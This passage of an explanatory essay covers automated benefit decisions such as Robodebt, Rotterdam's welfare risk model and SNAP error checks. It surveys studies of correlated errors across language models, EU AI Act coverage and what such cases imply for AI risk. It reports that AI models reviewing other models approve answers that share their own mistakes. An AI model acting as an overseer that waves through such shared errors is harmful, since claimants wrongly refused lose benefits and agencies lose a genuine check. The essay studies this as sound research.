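Appeals also correct fewer errors when the errors share a cause. Suppose 1,000 people receive wrong decisions and all of them appeal. If the errors are independent and reviewers miss one in ten, about 100 wrong decisions stand. If the reviewers apply the same faulty rule as the original officials, every wrong decision stands. This is roughly what happened to Dutch parents who objected to losing a year's benefit over a small gap in their paperwork.

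A single rule has advantages too. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, the philosopher Brian Hedden and the computer scientist Manish Raghavan (2026) defend what critics call "algorithmic monoculture", the use of one algorithm for all decisions of a certain kind. They suggest that a single algorithm may make discrimination and other faults easier to find and remove, because the outcomes depend directly on it.

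The benefit cases partly support them. An agency would have to reopen nearly every file to find 1,000 errors scattered among 100,000 decisions, but a small sample reveals a rule that is usually wrong. Easier detection didn't help in Australia, where the department went ahead even though its 2014 comparison of averaged and manual debts had exposed the problem.

Another of Hedden and Raghavan's arguments doesn't apply to benefits. Their main example is hiring, where critics fear that a shared algorithm will reject the same applicants for every job. Hedden and Raghavan reply that if the number of jobs is fixed, the same number of people will be left without one whether or not employers share an algorithm. The number of people an agency can accuse of owing money isn't fixed, so a bad rule can increase the total number accused.

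### Whether different AI models make the same mistakes

An agency using an AI model could try to avoid shared errors by having another company's model check the first one's work. This helps only if the two models tend to make different mistakes.

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared the answers of 71 language models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models both answered wrongly, they chose the same wrong answer about 60 per cent of the time, against a third by chance, since each question had three wrong options. Among 349 models on a different set of questions, the figure was 42 per cent, against 13 per cent by chance. Models from the same company were more likely to share wrong answers, but so were more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

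In a related test, Kim and colleagues used real CVs to simulate up to 20 employers, each interviewing the top quarter of applicants. If the employers had chosen at random, about 0.3 per cent of applicants would have been rejected by all 20. When each employer used a randomly chosen language model, around 20 per cent were rejected by all 20. Some of those applicants were presumably a poor match for the job, so not all of the gap is error. But anyone the models misjudged would have gained little by applying elsewhere.

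The researchers also had models grade one another. A model tended to overrate models less accurate than itself, because it marked an answer correct when it had made the same mistake. An AI that reviews benefit decisions could approve wrong refusals for the same reason.

Adding more models also has limits. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) gave 330 maths problems to 67 models from 21 providers. All 67 failed on the same 17 problems (5.2 per cent), so no vote among them could have produced the right answers. A statistical model based on how often pairs of models failed together predicted that all would fail on only 2.1 per cent of the problems.

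Seventeen problems is a small number, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3 to 8 per cent. A few faulty answer keys would noticeably change the estimate, and newer models may well solve some of the problems. The exact rate doesn't affect Chen's proof that two groups of models can have identical correlations between pairs and still differ in how often the whole group fails. An agency that has tested its models only in pairs therefore doesn't know how often all of them will be wrong together.

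*ClinEdge* (2026) found a similar pattern in medicine. Seven AI systems all failed the same 11 of 32 difficult patient cases, and six recommended the same operation for a patient who did not need surgery. *ClinEdge* deliberately used unusual cases, so the results are weak evidence about routine work. Pairs of systems agreed on 74 per cent of the verdicts, modestly above the 67 per cent expected by chance.

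Choosing models that differ more may reduce shared mistakes. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) measured how alike 38 models were in the structure of their writing. They compressed pairs of answers together using a program that shortens text by exploiting repeated patterns, so answers with a similar structure compressed better. They also compared the models' mistakes on ten unrelated sets of questions. The least similar pairs of models still agreed on wrong answers more often than chance would predict, but the excess was about half that of the most similar pairs. Whether a team of dissimilar models performs better remains untested.

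A serious objection to all these measurements is that models may fail the same questions simply because those questions are hard, just as two students who have never met will both fail the hardest questions in an exam. When Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) allowed for the difficulty of each question in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, much of the excess agreement between models disappeared, and for some pairs it turned slightly negative.

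But the researchers had to estimate difficulty from the models' own results. If all the models share a blind spot, the questions it affects will look hard. Jo and colleagues found that models from one company appeared nearly independent when compared only with one another, but much more alike when the comparison included other companies' models. They could not tell which explanation was right for the main set of proprietary models.

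It makes little difference to a claimant whether every model gets a case wrong because the case is hard or because the models learned from similar text. The cause matters more to the agency. If the cases are hard for everyone, the agency needs a better model or a well-trained official, whereas a different kind of model might avoid a blind spot that current models share.

### When one model repeats itself

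A single model can also make the same mistake again and again. Benefit law is full of exceptions to exceptions. For example, a claimant may be exempt from a condition unless something else cancels the exemption. Simpson, Kozak and Doake (2026), in *Confidently Wrong*, tested language models on rules of this kind. In March 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 gave the wrong answer in 7 of 68 scenarios based on an invented law about certifying spacecraft. When the researchers repeated those seven scenarios ten times each, all 70 answers were wrong.

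In those March tests, every mistake was a wrongful refusal. The researchers rewrote the instructions to make the model consider each exemption separately. This cut the wrongful refusals from seven to four, but the model then wrongly approved 20 applicants.

By April, the model's error rate on the same scenarios had fallen from about 10 per cent to 1.5 per cent, although its name had not changed. Robodebt's formula stayed the same long enough for lawyers to examine it, but if a benefit agency had tested this model in March, the results would no longer have described the software it was using in April. The next unannounced change could just as easily raise the error rate.

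Simpson and colleagues work for Aethis, a company that sells an alternative, so they have an interest in the result. In their system, language models help write the rules and conventional software applies them. It matched the intended answers in all 225 scenarios across the study's four subjects. It would remove one kind of error, but it would also have applied Robodebt's averaging rule perfectly, so someone still has to check that the rule matches the law.

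### How benefit agencies use AI

Benefit agencies have mostly used machine learning to decide whom to check. From 2017 to 2021, the city of Rotterdam used a model built with the consultancy Accenture to score its welfare recipients. Each year it investigated the roughly 1,000 people with the highest scores. Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom, obtained the model, its code and some of its training data.

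The model used 315 pieces of information, including people's language skills and caseworkers' comments on their appearance. It was trained on past investigations that labelled both accidental and deliberate breaches as "fraud". By the city's own estimate, it was only 50 per cent more accurate than choosing people at random. If random checks had found a breach in 20 cases out of 100, for example, checks based on the model would have found 30, and investigators would still have investigated 70 people who had done nothing wrong.

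Lighthouse Reports changed one characteristic at a time in a person's record and kept the rest the same. Being young, female or a parent raised the score, as did weak Dutch language skills. The journalists had no data on whether these groups broke the rules more often, so they could test how the model treated them but not how often it was wrong about them. Rotterdam suspended the model in 2021 after its own checks found bias that the city could not remove.

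Chohlas-Wood (2026) reports in *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* that many American states use predictive models to choose which food stamp cases to check. These states will soon have a much stronger reason to find errors, because from October 2027 a state must pay part of the cost of the benefit if its payment errors reach 6 per cent of the money it issues. The error rate includes underpayments as well as overpayments, so a state can't lower it simply by paying people less. Some states have nonetheless considered restricting eligibility or leaving the programme.

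Generative AI is still largely unproven for this work. Chohlas-Wood simulated a system in which a language model reads each case file and flags possible mistakes, such as a wage that doesn't match the payslip. An experienced official then checks each flag before the state pays anything. Under the simulation's main assumptions, using risk scores alone cost about seven times as much as combining them with AI flags.

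This design avoids some of Robodebt's worst features. The official corrects the amount in advance, so the family doesn't receive a bill years later, and the model checks for amounts that are too low as well as too high. But the simulation assumes that the model catches 80 per cent of the errors visible in the files, and that each catch or miss is independent of the others. A model that misapplied a state's rule on housing costs would miss the same error in file after file. It could still catch 80 per cent of errors overall, while nearly all the errors it missed affected families with high rents.

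Other recent systems don't use AI in this sense. In The New Daily's *We said 'never again' after Robodebt*, the Australian MP Kate Chaney describes a program that calculates support packages for older people. An assessor meets the person and enters their details but cannot change the result. Chaney points out that most government automation is much simpler than AI, and argues that the same rules should cover both.

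### What the EU's AI Act would cover

The European Union's AI Act takes a narrower approach. It probably wouldn't cover a simple averaging rule like Robodebt's, because it applies only to systems that "infer" how to produce their output. Spreadsheets, manually programmed scripts and simple forecasts from historical averages fall outside the Act's definition, according to the National Law Review's summary of the European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025).

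MiDAS is slightly harder to classify. The Act's exclusion of rules written by people is the better fit for its logic trees, because the agency wrote them itself. But the European Commission's guidelines count some "expert systems" as AI. These systems, such as early programs for medical diagnosis, draw conclusions from knowledge that human specialists have encoded, and a lawyer could argue that MiDAS's trees encoded officials' knowledge of fraud. The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice could settle the question.

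Whether the Act covers some statistical models is also disputed. The guidelines appear to exclude certain uses of logistic regression, a long-established method of estimating the probability of an outcome. The Irish Council for Civil Liberties disagrees, arguing in *AI system definition guidelines fail to provide clarity* that the Act covers logistic regression when an agency uses it to decide who can get benefits. The outcome of this dispute could affect systems like the Dutch risk model, which added up points for each indicator, as logistic regression models often do.

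If a system does count as AI, the Act's high-risk category is broad. The European Commission, for example, treats software that flags possible fraud in benefit applications as high-risk, even if an official then decides the case. A chatbot that advises an official on the law in a particular person's case is also high-risk. But a tool that only summarises medical reports can be exempt from most of the duties, provided the official reviews the relevant information before deciding. That exemption depends on officials checking carefully even when they are short of time.

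The Commission published its draft guidelines on high-risk systems in May 2026, according to Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system?* (2026). The duties for these systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026, as Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to December 2027 for benefit systems.

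Under the narrow definition, an agency could avoid the high-risk duties by replacing a carefully tested AI model with a crude formula, even if the formula harmed more people. Europe's separate restrictions on fully automated decisions would still apply.

### What the cases imply for AI risk

Some writers on AI risk see cases like these as evidence that AI could harm whole societies through ordinary errors, without a hostile machine or a criminal user. The important ingredients, in their view, are a plausible mistake, a system that can easily repeat it, and institutions that are slow to stop it. The writer Cathy O'Neil made a similar argument in 2016, writing that scale turns harmful algorithms "from local nuisances into tsunami forces" (quoted in Hedden and Raghavan).

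Others see failures of law and politics of a kind that predates computers. Beach called Robodebt "a fiasco in public administration" and an abrogation of ministerial responsibility. Supporters of this view can also point to the Dutch recovery rule and Australian income apportionment, which officials applied largely by hand.

Robodebt is also an imperfect example of harm without bad intent, because officials misled Cabinet and the Ombudsman. Michigan is a better example, because there is little sign that anyone there set out to accuse innocent people, though the agency did choose to treat an unanswered questionnaire as proof of lying. None of the programs developed aims of its own, so these cases provide no evidence about whether an advanced AI system might.

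The size of the harm is another point of disagreement. People lost homes and savings, and some died. But "catastrophic risk" in debates about AI usually means mass death or the collapse of a society, and these cases came nowhere near that. Governments kept paying benefits, held elections, and eventually returned much of the money. Someone who thinks AI could cause a catastrophe needs further reasons to believe an error could do far more damage, or do it too quickly for anyone to intervene.

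One such reason might be that many institutions come to depend on similar models. Robodebt stayed within Australia's benefit system, and the Federal Court could stop it because its judges did not rely on the department's software or legal advice. Suppose the department, the Ombudsman's office and the tribunal had all asked AI models whether averaging was lawful. If the models had all made the same error, three apparently independent opinions would have been little better evidence than one. The Australian agencies came close to this without AI, by relying on one another's assurances.

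So far there is little evidence that AI errors spread between institutions in this way. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, found that three companies' models made strongly correlated errors (0.77 on average) on 568 forecasting questions. However, the models were old by 2026, and some correlation is unavoidable because a surprising event makes every forecaster wrong in the same direction.

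Spiro then examined 179 questions that were open both before and after ChatGPT's launch in November 2022, and found no sign that the models' errors had influenced human forecasters. The forecasters were skilled and did better than the models, and the study was too small to rule out a modest effect. A caseworker with a long queue of files and a model that is usually right might be easier to influence.
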